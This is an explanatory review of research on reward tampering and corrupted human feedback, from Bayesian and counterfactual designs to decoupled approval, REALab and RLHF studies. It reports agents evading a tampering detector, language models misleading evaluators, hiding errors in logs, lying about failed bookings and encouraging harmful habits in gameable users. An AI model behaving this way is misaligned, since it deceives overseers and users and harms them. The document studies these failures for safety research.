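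The corruption test misses a problem in the coin-toss case. Each parent is equally likely to name either career, so asking the father does not change the agent's expected belief, and the test would allow it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *unriggable*. But the agent still chooses whose answer becomes its goal, and the father's answer differs from the mother's half the time. Learning is uninfluenceable only in the last case, where asking either parent reveals the same fact.

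Armstrong and colleagues also point out that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid that, designers have to define in advance exactly what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. But interactive reward learning became popular because it let people avoid such upfront definitions.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent's learning process is uninfluenceable, but the agent ignores the possibility that someone will replace that process when it makes plans. The agent then has no reason to resist if the learning goes wrong and the user switches it to a fixed predictor.

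### Where the designs can fail

The designer has to give a Bayesian agent a model of how people give feedback. The agent cannot check this model against the true reward, which it never observes. Suppose it wrongly believes that the fool is as reliable as the expert. It still cannot plan to shift its beliefs, because it expects the fool to call each object bad half the time. But it now values either visit at 1 and goes to whoever is nearer. If that is the fool, it delivers both objects, and the true reward averages 0. An agent that instead underrates the user's reliability may ignore a correction that it should have followed.

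Good models of feedback are hard to find, partly because people's answers depend on how a question is worded. In an experiment from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compared paths a vehicle could take. The researchers asked some of them which path they preferred "to start with", a wording chosen to draw attention to the reward along the path and where the vehicle ended up. A model based on those two factors fitted their answers better than it fitted answers to a neutral question. A model that fits one wording may therefore mislead an agent when the wording changes.

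The designs also leave the agent with a reason to seek information, sometimes by unacceptable means. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcibly interrogates its user. In the example with the expert, information raises the expected reward from 0 to 1. If the expert refuses to answer, the agent could gain up to 1 by forcing an answer, unless it already expects coercion to reduce the true reward by more than that. The definition of uninfluenceable learning does not rule this out, because a forced answer can be honest.

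The counterfactual design does not need a hand-written model of feedback, because the agent can learn from experience how the user updates the predictor and then predict what would have happened under the default policy. But that policy has to lead to informative situations without manipulating anyone. Everitt and Hutter suggest a policy that seeks out knowledge, or a random one. Even with a good default policy, the agent may ignore a real correction because the user would have had no reason to make it under that policy. For example, if the agent invents a harmful new way of cleaning, the user may object to it, but would have had nothing to object to if the agent had stood in the hall.

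Computation is a further obstacle. The counterfactual agent has to simulate a second stream of feedback and train the predictor on it, in principle at every step. An exact Bayesian agent has to weigh every combination of world, feedback process and reward function it considers possible.

Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, considers the integrated Bayesian agent clearly the best design. He sees the computation it needs as its only downside and expects computation to be a bottleneck for the other designs too. This seems too favourable, since a wrong model of feedback can make the agent fail however much computing power it has. He also worries that guarantees against tampering depend on modelling choices, a worry that applies to all the designs. In the gridworld, for example, stepping on either of the two value tiles raises the reward, but this counts as tampering only because the designer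 declared those tiles to be part of the predictor.

### When people's preferences change

These designs assume that the user has a fixed true reward, which honest feedback reveals. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object that people change their minds, often for good reasons, and that AI systems can influence those changes. In their model, a person's cognitive state includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change which state the person is in.

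One of their examples is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first Bob rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once they have convinced him, he rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, three steps of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. The system will therefore convince him, much as an agent with a dynamic reward function and a naive predictor would.

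Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences avoids this. Carroll and colleagues link that approach to the work on reward tampering, and it corresponds to the stationary function. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will keep him one. If he recovers by chance, it will try to convert him back. Retraining the predictor may not help, because Bob will say he likes things as they are.

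The system could instead use the preferences Bob would have had if it had left him alone, which resembles the counterfactual function. This allows for changes that happen without the system, but gives no credit for improvements that only the system could bring about. It therefore suits a tutor or a therapy chatbot poorly, since their purpose is to change people. It can also be hard to tell what would have happened without the system.

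A second example shows why a better formula may not solve the problem. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and she does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. After exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only the numbers must treat them the same way.

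They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages questionable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious one lets the system act only if every possible version of the person would prefer the result to inaction, so the system does nothing in either Bob's or Diana's case.

The theorems still show that an agent has no direct incentive to corrupt its feedback if the assumptions hold, but the objection limits the cases they cover. AIgov's forged approvals are clearly corrupt, even without a theory of changing preferences. An assistant that gradually shifts its user's tastes is a harder case, because someone first has to decide whether the new tastes are a corruption of the old ones or an improvement on them.

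*Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that interaction helps to construct people's preferences as well as reveal them. On this view, satisfying the preferences people express cannot be the whole goal, since a system can do that by shaping what they want as well as by respecting it.

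## 2020: decoupled approval, a test in deep reinforcement learning

The Bayesian and counterfactual designs need an agent that plans with a model of the world. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that usually has no such model. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind looked for a defence against tampering that fits into this setting with few changes. In their method, *decoupled approval*, people judge an action that the agent may not have taken.

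### Two draws from one policy

*Approval* is a human judgement of how good an action is, taking into account its long-term consequences. Someone who approves of the cleaning robot rolling towards the kitchen has already considered that the kitchen is dirty. The agent therefore doesn't need to look ahead, and training favours the action with the highest expected approval in each state. This removes one reason to tamper, because the agent gains nothing by getting into a position where it could tamper later. It can still learn to tamper if a single action is enough.

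Decoupling is meant to deal with that single action. In each state $s$, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks people about the other, the *query action* $k$. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely according to the answer. People judge $a$ only if the two draws are the same.

Suppose the robot can either sweep or drive under the low shelf that presses the praise button on its head. If it drives under the shelf while asking about sweeping, the false praise goes to sweeping. Over many steps, the shelf presses the button equally often whichever action the robot is asking about, so the false praise doesn't reinforce one action more than the other.

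Unlike the random questions in the 2017 theorem, these questions always concern the agent's current state. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) gives this choice some support, although it studied learning speed rather than tampering. It extended TAMER, an older method for training agents on human approval, with feedback about other actions and other states. Feedback about other actions was more immediately useful, because the agent already knew how to return to the state where it could try them.

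A supervisor could also judge each action before the agent carries it out. The action could not then corrupt its own score, although damage from earlier actions might remain. Uesato and colleagues use this scheme to explain the idea but consider it impractical because the agent has to wait for a person at every step, whereas decoupled approval lets the supervisor answer later.

Question-answering systems allow a stricter separation. In a *counterfactual oracle*, which *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) analyses, a biased coin determines whether people read each answer, and the system is rewarded for being correct only when nobody reads it. An answer that influences the world by being read is therefore never rewarded. A robot can't use this scheme as easily, because its actions affect the flat whether or not anyone scores them.

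### Why the false praise cancels out

Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval of query action $k$ in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the state that follows the action $a$. The proof assumes that tampering shifts all feedback equally, so that the observed approval is

$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}.$$

The shift $c_{s'}$ can depend on what the agent did, through $s'$, but not on what it asked about. The no-free-lunch theorem showed that some such limit is necessary.

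*Policy gradient* methods adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy $\pi_\theta$ directly. The decoupled version uses the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)$ is the direction that makes $k$ more likely. High approval moves the parameters far in that direction. Replacing $k$ with $a$ gives ordinary approval learning, so the change to the algorithm is small.

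The average update, leaving out $\alpha$, splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]
=\mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]
+\mathbb E[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

The corruption and the gradient can have separate averages because the agent drew $a$ and $k$ independently. The last average is zero, since the probabilities of all possible queries always add up to 1:

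$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\sum_k\pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Only the true approval remains. In ordinary approval learning, the queried action is the action taken, so the corruption and the gradient depend on the same sampled action and the two cannot be split.

Suppose sweeping has a true approval of 1 and driving under the shelf has 0, but the button adds 10 to any feedback. Ordinary approval learning compares 1 with 10, so the robot learns to drive under the shelf. With decoupled approval, if the robot drives under the shelf with probability $p$, feedback averages $1+10p$ for questions about sweeping and $10p$ for questions about driving under the shelf, so sweeping scores 1 higher whatever $p$ is.

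The table shows single updates when $p$ is one half. It assumes that one parameter controls the policy, namely the log-odds of sweeping.

| Action taken | Query action | Observed approval | Push towards sweeping |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sweep | Sweep | 1 | +0.5 |
| Shelf | Sweep | 11 | +5.5 |
| Sweep | Shelf | 0 | 0 |
| Shelf | Shelf | 10 | −5.0 |

The four cases are equally likely, and the average push is +0.25, the same as it would be without the button. In ordinary approval learning, only the first and last cases can occur, and their average is −2.25.

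The corruption cancels only on average, though, and it makes individual updates much noisier. In this example, it raises their standard deviation from 0.25 to about 3.7, so the robot needs roughly 220 times as many updates to find the right direction with the same precision. The noise shrinks as the robot drives under the shelf less often.

A correct average update also does not guarantee that a neural network ends up with the best policy, because training can get stuck at a worse one. Uesato and colleagues prove the weaker result that, for a policy mixing two fixed strategies, the average update never shifts the mix towards the strategy with lower true approval.

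### When tampering favours itself

The assumption about equal shifts is strong, and Uesato and colleagues expect many real cases to violate it. Their main concern is *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise only the feedback given about those same actions. For example, a chatbot's confident tone might lead people to take confidence as a sign of knowledge. They would then rate confident answers higher, but not careful ones.

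For the robot, what matters is how the button changes the marks while it is under the shelf.

| Effect of the button | Average mark for sweeping | Average mark for the shelf | Lead for sweeping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adds 10 to every mark | $1+10p$ | $10p$ | $1$ |
| Replaces every mark with 10 | $1+9p$ | $10p$ | $1-p$ |
| Adds 10 only to marks for the shelf | $1$ | $10p$ | $1-10p$ |

The middle row violates the assumption of a constant shift, but sweeping stays ahead unless the robot is always under the shelf. So whether the corruption affects all questions equally matters more than its exact form.

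In the last row, the average mark is 1 for the safe route and $10p$ for tampering, so training reinforces tampering once $p$ exceeds 0.1. A robot that starts out driving under the shelf 5% of the time will, on average, do so less often as training continues. One that starts at 20% will do it more often, and each increase in $p$ raises the average mark for tampering further. Decoupling therefore helps only if tampering is rare to begin with. Ordinary approval learning would reinforce tampering from any starting rate, because the robot gets a mark of 10 instead of 1 whenever it drives under the shelf.

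Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantees would still hold if the agent took self-aggrandizing actions with a small enough probability, but they leave the proof to future work. The threshold depends on the size of the reward for tampering. If the button added 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.1%. A robot that tried random actions even 1% of the time, choosing evenly between its two options, would press the button with a probability of at least 0.5%, which is above that threshold.

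### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning. Their version keeps an estimate $Q(s,k)$ of each action's approval. After each question, it moves the estimate for $k$ part of the way towards the observed approval:

$$Q(s,k)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,k)+\alpha\,\tilde d,\qquad
\alpha=\frac{\alpha_0}{M(s)\,\pi_K(k\mid s)}.$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is a constant, $M(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, and $\pi_K(k\mid s)$ is the probability of asking about $k$. Dividing by that probability, called *importance weighting*, gives rare questions larger updates to make up for how seldom they are asked.

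This weight is needed even when the action and the query are drawn independently, because the policy determines both draws and changes during training. Suppose the robot prefers the shelf for half its training and sweeping for the other half, and follows its preference 90% of the time.

| | Average mark for sweeping | Average mark for the shelf |
|---|---:|---:|
| While it prefers the shelf | 10 | 9 |
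| While it prefers sweeping | 2 | 1 |
| Average over all questions, unweighted | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Average with importance weights | 6 | 5 |

Sweeping leads the shelf by 1 in both periods. But most questions about the shelf come from the period when the robot is often under it and all marks are high, while most questions about sweeping come from the period when marks are low, so the unweighted average makes the shelf look far better. The weights make both periods count equally for both actions, which restores sweeping's lead of 1.

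Uesato and colleagues call this *confounding*. They prove that with the weights, the difference between the estimates for any two actions converges to the true difference in approval. The proof only works if the robot keeps asking about every action, so the algorithm never lets any query become too rare. It can still phase out random exploration in the actions the robot takes. The policy gradient version needs no extra weight, because the gradient of a logarithm already divides by the probability of the query.

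They tested the algorithms in a tiny simulated problem with the same numbers as the robot example, running each one 100 times from random starting estimates. With decoupling and importance weights, Q-learning favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. Without the weights it did so in 15 runs, and without decoupling in none. The decoupled policy gradient did so in 95 runs, and the ordinary policy gradient in none. The decoupled version failed when its starting point was so unfavourable that it hardly ever tried the honest action.

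Omitting the weights is less harmful when the agent is initially unlikely to tamper. In that case, decoupled Q-learning often still reached the honest policy, while ordinary approval learning immediately shifted to tampering.

A broader test used 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten states, four actions, and corruption larger than the true rewards. The decoupled policy gradient reached at least 80% of the approver's true reward in every problem, while ordinary approval learning did so in 35%.

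### Feedback made of blocks

In most simulations, the agent cannot touch the channel that carries rewards to the learning algorithm, so these simulations can't test a defence against tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform that puts the feedback inside the simulated world.

REALab stores each number in a *register*, as the distance between two movable blocks called the base and the offset. When the feedback program approves of an action, it sets this distance, and the agent's learning algorithm then reads it. An agent that pushes or throws a block therefore changes its own feedback. Moving the offset block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the base block corrupts every later reading.

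Uesato and colleagues ran their main experiment on a task called Unlock Door. The agent sees a 3D room in first person and collects small apples worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor opens the door to another room with a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. Smaller distortions did not count, even those large enough to reverse the ranking of two similar actions.

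The researchers simulated the approval signal instead of collecting it from people. They first trained an agent on the true rewards, with no registers in between, and then used its estimates of each action's long-term value as approval. They call this approver *tampering-agnostic* because it isn't designed to give tampering lower approval. A real supervisor may likewise fail to recognise a new way of tampering.

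The approval agents trained for eight hours, or about 100 million steps, and the agent that maximised ordinary rewards trained for 24 hours. The results below are averages over 5,000 episodes.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary rewards read from registers | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
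| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without importance weights | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, no registers involved | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% rate was presumably accidental. The decoupled policy gradient matched that rate. Decoupled Q-learning stayed at twice that, perhaps because the importance weights work less well with a neural network than with a table.

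Approval and short-sighted training accounted for most of the fall in tampering, cutting the rate from 78% to 18% or 26% before decoupling. An ordinary approval agent never went looking for a register, but if it came across one while collecting apples, it would throw a block to raise its feedback and then go back to collecting apples. Decoupling cut the remaining tampering by more than half, and the agent mostly ignored the blocks.

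The gain in task performance is clear for Q-learning, but for the policy gradient it is only 0.3, which is less than the amount by which runs of the same agent can vary. The tampering rates are more reliable. For the approval agents, they varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, although each agent had only two runs. The ordinary reward agent's rate varied by 20 points.

Decoupling made no clear difference on another task, in which the agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. Approval agents tampered in about 1% of episodes with or without decoupling, and decoupled Q-learning in 3%. The researchers had trained this approver to avoid tampering. Earlier approvers without that training had often tampered on this task themselves, and so had the agents that learned from them. Decoupling keeps false feedback from rewarding an action, but it can't help if the supervisor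 actually approves of tampering.

The experiments also provide little evidence about self-aggrandizing actions. Pushing a block changes the distance by roughly the same amount whatever the query was, so REALab's registers nearly satisfy the assumption behind the proof. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that they don't satisfy it exactly. One possible reason is that the query also passes through a register, so the agent could disturb the query as well as the answer.

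Imitation learning, which copies a demonstrator's actions, performed much worse with the registers. Both imitation agents did well with clean feedback, but when the demonstrator's choice was sent as a number through a register, one kept roughly half its return and the other a quarter. A constant shift doesn't change the order of approval scores, but when the number stands for an action, the same shift changes which action it represents.

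### A detector that the agent learned to evade

A more obvious remedy is to detect tampering and penalize it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled episodes with and without tampering, then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the network's output indicated possible tampering. The episode ended if the estimated probability of tampering was above one half.

The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on a fully trained agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. This agent spun between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time, whereas the ordinary agent moved one block straight to its destination.

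Adding the same detector to the agent trained on true rewards, which had no incentive to tamper, reduced its accidental tampering from 6% to 2%. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend using detection alongside decoupled approval, so that any tampering the detector misses at least brings no reward.

Developers could also keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release a system. In this experiment, that would have worked on the ordinary agent. Relying on the detector is riskier when it is also used in training, because tampering may seem to disappear when the agent has only learned to hide it.

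### What the supervisor has to foresee

The simulated approver already knew how to do the task. The theory similarly assumes that people know the environment well enough for their approval to lead to the best long-term result. To give such approval, a person has to consider what would follow from the query action. Decoupling makes this harder, because the person can watch the results of the action taken but has to imagine those of the query action.

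Human approvers also have to decide how well to assume the agent will act after the action they are judging. The simulated approver scored each action as though the agent would act perfectly afterwards. Suppose the quickest route for the cleaning robot runs along the top of a staircase. That route is best for a robot that never slips, but a clumsy robot should take a longer one. Ideally, approval would reflect how the robot behaves now and change as it improves, but Uesato and colleagues doubt that people would find it natural to judge this way.

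Supervisors would find it easier to judge an action after seeing its results, but waiting for them weakens the protection. *MONA* (2025), which applies short-sighted training to language models, describes a range of options. At the far end, the supervisor plays out the whole episode and scores each action by the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

People would find a high-level action such as "clean under the sofa" much easier to judge than a motor command such as a change in wheel speed, and Uesato and colleagues expect real systems to use high-level actions. Short-sightedness protects less against tampering in such systems, because an agent that would never plan ten steps towards a register may choose a single action that contains all ten. Uesato and colleagues see this as a reason to combine short-sighted training with decoupling.

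The amount of feedback required is another obstacle. Nobody can answer 100 million questions, and the experiments did not try to reduce the number. Uesato and colleagues point to two later methods that needed less than 15 minutes of human feedback. An agent trained with one, based on TAMER, learned the Atari game Bowling, and an agent trained with the other, based on a similar method called COACH, learned simple 3D Minecraft levels. But those agents asked about what they had just done, so the results do not show how much feedback a decoupled version would need.

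Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared drafts of both papers on the forum LessWrong before publication. One reader liked the idea of placing feedback inside the environment but was nervous about "reliance on a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is". The worry applies to the proof, because a designer who assumes that all feedback shifts equally has to know something about tampering that hasn't happened yet.

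### Tampering without a motive

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) place decoupled approval in a wider family of methods. They divide the world into ordinary and *delicate* parts. Delicate parts are hard to specify a reward for and easy for an agent to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs or the machinery that produces rewards. Their agents score each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have after a default action, so an agent gains nothing by changing that part.

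In one example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, but the new agent goes the long way because it scores its options as though the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does.

Decoupled approval fits this scheme if the reward machinery is the delicate part and the default is a second draw from the agent's own policy. The corruption in each answer comes from that draw, not from the action being judged. The agent's own policy is a poor default once it tampers often, which also explains the threshold of 0.1 for self-aggrandizing actions. Using a trusted policy that never drove under the shelf as the default would avoid this problem, but the robot would then get feedback only in the states that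 policy visits.

Farquhar and colleagues add a condition that they say earlier work had not acknowledged. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that ordinary behaviour is unlikely to damage it by accident. For example, when their ice cream agent takes a random action 10% of the time, it sometimes pushes the person into the river by mistake and then takes the short path, which is now clear. Its average reward rises from 1 to 1.43.

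The decoupled policy gradient agent disturbed the rewards in REALab in 6% of episodes, but they were stable enough for it to do well. People's tastes may be less stable. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommendation system whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Removing the system's incentive to change users' interests slowed the drift in those interests, with little effect on how well the system predicted clicks. But the interests still drifted, and even a system that picked articles at random caused some drift.

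## 2022 to 2026: language models that learn to influence the people who rate them

In REALab, an agent had to find and push a block before it could change its own feedback. A language model can influence its feedback more directly, because its actions are text that people must read before they rate it. An invented statistic earns the same reward as a correct answer if it impresses the reader equally. In 2022, Perez and colleagues showed that dialogue models tend to repeat users' opinions back to them, which is known as *sycophancy*. Many researchers suspected that the cause was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human ratings. From 2024 onwards, several groups measured how RLHF changes the ratings people give.

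As in the chain that Everitt and Hutter drew, a model can corrupt what people see or change the people themselves. If people see everything, stay as they were and still reward the wrong thing, only the feedback is corrupt. (Models can also edit the code that computes their reward, but that needs no human rater at all.)

Any of these kinds of influence may or may not be deliberate. Influence is *merely reinforced* if the model gives certain replies because similar ones scored well in training, much as the robot kept returning to the shelf that pressed its praise button. It is *planned* if the model predicts how a reply will affect the rater and picks the reply for that reason. Approval could rise in either case, so comparing a model before and after training cannot distinguish them.

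### More convincing, but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check work that two language models produced before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long texts and gave arguments for its answers. The other wrote Python programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

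For the reading task, the team trained one reward predictor on human verdicts on similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a predictor, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. A pilot study had shown that people mostly try a few simple tests.

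| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong work approved, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain the increase. The evaluators hadn't become careless either, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

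The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and defended a wrong answer consistently, while the earlier version sometimes argued for one choice and then the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which forced evaluators to rely on their tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The earlier version's program passed 58% of the official tests but usually failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

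The model corrupted the evaluators' view of its work, though they still wanted correct work and reported their judgements honestly. The programming result can be explained without assuming that the model planned to fool anyone. That training used two automatic tests and involved no people, yet the model ended up writing code that fooled them.

The evaluators' verdicts did not go back into training either. In interactive reward learning, the predictor would have learned from those verdicts, with 48 instead of 30 out of every 100 wrong programs counted as good.

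### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported serious problems with the reading task. The training program cut each text to a few hundred tokens (pieces of words), although the texts averaged about 5,000. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened texts no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward predictor received only the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, and none of the text. Training therefore had almost no way to reward an argument for being right rather than just sounding right.

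They re-ran the version that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time giving the whole text to both the model and the predictor. They also switched to a newer model that could take in that much text, and let it reason before answering. The new model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had finished at about 50%, no better than guessing.

A further run used the newer model but left the text out again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original setup, did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little about the task, but it may not fully explain why training made the original model slightly worse.

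In their critique, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators or re-run the programming task. The study's code had cut off about a third of the programming problems too, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on that task.

In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that many companies cut long inputs to save computing power. They also say they kept the text from the predictor to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. That is a fair defence of the predictor, but it doesn't explain why the model itself could not read the text. The reading results show that people are easy to mislead when a model has learned little except how to persuade, but they are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model.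 The programming result is stronger evidence, though it comes from only ten evaluators.

### When the evaluator sees only the log

Careful evaluators with plenty of time can still go wrong if part of the model's work happens out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards in that case. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a course of events $s$, and let $O(s)$ be what the evaluator sees of it. The evaluator forms a belief $B$ about what may have happened and rates accordingly, so the value that the predictor learns is

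$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s').$$

In one of their examples, an assistant installs a driver for a graphics card and then tries to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. The evaluator reads only the log. The assistant can add a short command that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace. If the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped there, which is worth 1, or to have hidden a failure, which is worth −5. The evaluator therefore values such a log at the average, −2.

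| What happened | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Driver installed, CUDA not attempted | 1 | −2 |
| Driver and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error in the log | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An assistant that logs its errors is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. An assistant that hides them is worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3, but the evaluator values it at (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide its errors.

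Training favours honest logging if the evaluator is suspicious enough. If the evaluator thinks a silent log hides a failure with probability 0.9, the value of a silent log drops to −4.4, below that of an admitted failure. The switch comes at a probability of 5/6. But suspicion also penalises an assistant that had good reason to stop. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten. The best plan is then to install only the driver, which has a value of 1, but this also produces a silent log and gets −4.4. An honest attempt at CUDA gets an average of −2.5, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail, because it shows that the assistant is hiding nothing.

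Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation*. They call the second *overjustification*, which means that the assistant gives up true value to make a better impression. They prove that if none of the truly best policies gets the highest rating, the highest-rated policy shows at least one of these failures. They assume that the same events always produce the same log.

The team also tried telling the learning algorithm exactly what the evaluator believes after seeing each log. This produced the best policy in three of four simulated cases, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the example with even odds. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the algorithm cannot learn separate values for the two kinds of success, however many ratings of the same logs it receives.

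Here too the model corrupts the evaluator's view. The evaluator in these calculations is a formula, so they show what RLHF would reward but not how real people read logs. Lang and colleagues use a definition of deception that requires systematically producing false beliefs for some gain, and a model can meet it through reinforcement alone.

### Training on thumbs-up from simulated users

Unlike most paid raters, users rate conversations about their own lives, and the model often knows something about them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the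 chatbot to give more replies like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down.

| Conversation | What the chatbot learned | Where the corruption lies |
|---|---|---|
| A user longs to return to a harmful habit | To encourage the habit | Feedback: the user sees the whole reply and rewards bad advice |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip | View: the user cannot see the tool fail |
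| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | To leave out the dangers | Person: the user tries it, enjoys it and rates later replies higher |
| A user asks a political question | To agree, even with extreme views | Feedback: the user rewards agreement |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, except some about trying something harmful. The bad behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. It also appeared in larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters.

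Most people presumably would not reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first kind of conversation with a mix of users. Most gave sensible ratings, and a small share were *gameable*, meaning they approved of harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else proper advice.

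A chatbot can learn to target gameable users even if they make up only 2% of all users. Suppose these users give a thumbs-up only to encouragement, and everyone else gives one only to a warning. A chatbot that always warns gets a thumbs-up from 98% of users, and one that always encourages gets it from 2%. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can get it from everyone. Targeting the 2% doesn't lower its ratings from other users, so nothing in the ratings discourages it. The chatbot could recognize the gullible users from other differences in their descriptions, without an explicit statement that they were gullible.

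The team tried two remedies during training. Adding standard safety data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even at 75% of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for instance by mentioning the weather. An agent in REALab had evaded its detector in much the same way.

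Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot scored the same as it had before training, because the tests did not contain the cues that triggered its bad behaviour.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had no real users. Williams and colleagues concede that conversations in which a user enjoys something harmful are unrealistic. They argue that the result for 2% makes this less important, since only a few of a developer's millions of users would have to rate this way for the problem to arise.

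### Did the chatbot plan it?

Williams and colleagues looked for signs of planning by having a trained chatbot write down its reasoning before each reply, where the user could not see it. They gave it two versions of the same user that differed only in the traits linked to being gameable. When the chatbot encouraged a gameable user's harmful habit, it almost always described this in its reasoning as good for the user. Quite often, it also expressed a willingness there to manipulate or deceive the user for the user's own benefit. It rarely expressed openly harmful motives.

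If the written reasoning reflects what produced the reply, this is evidence of planning. But earlier research found that language models' written reasoning can differ from the process that produces their answers. The chatbot had also never written such reasoning during this training. It might have produced a justification for a reply that training had already made likely. Williams and colleagues lean towards this explanation and call the effect *motivated reasoning*, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do.

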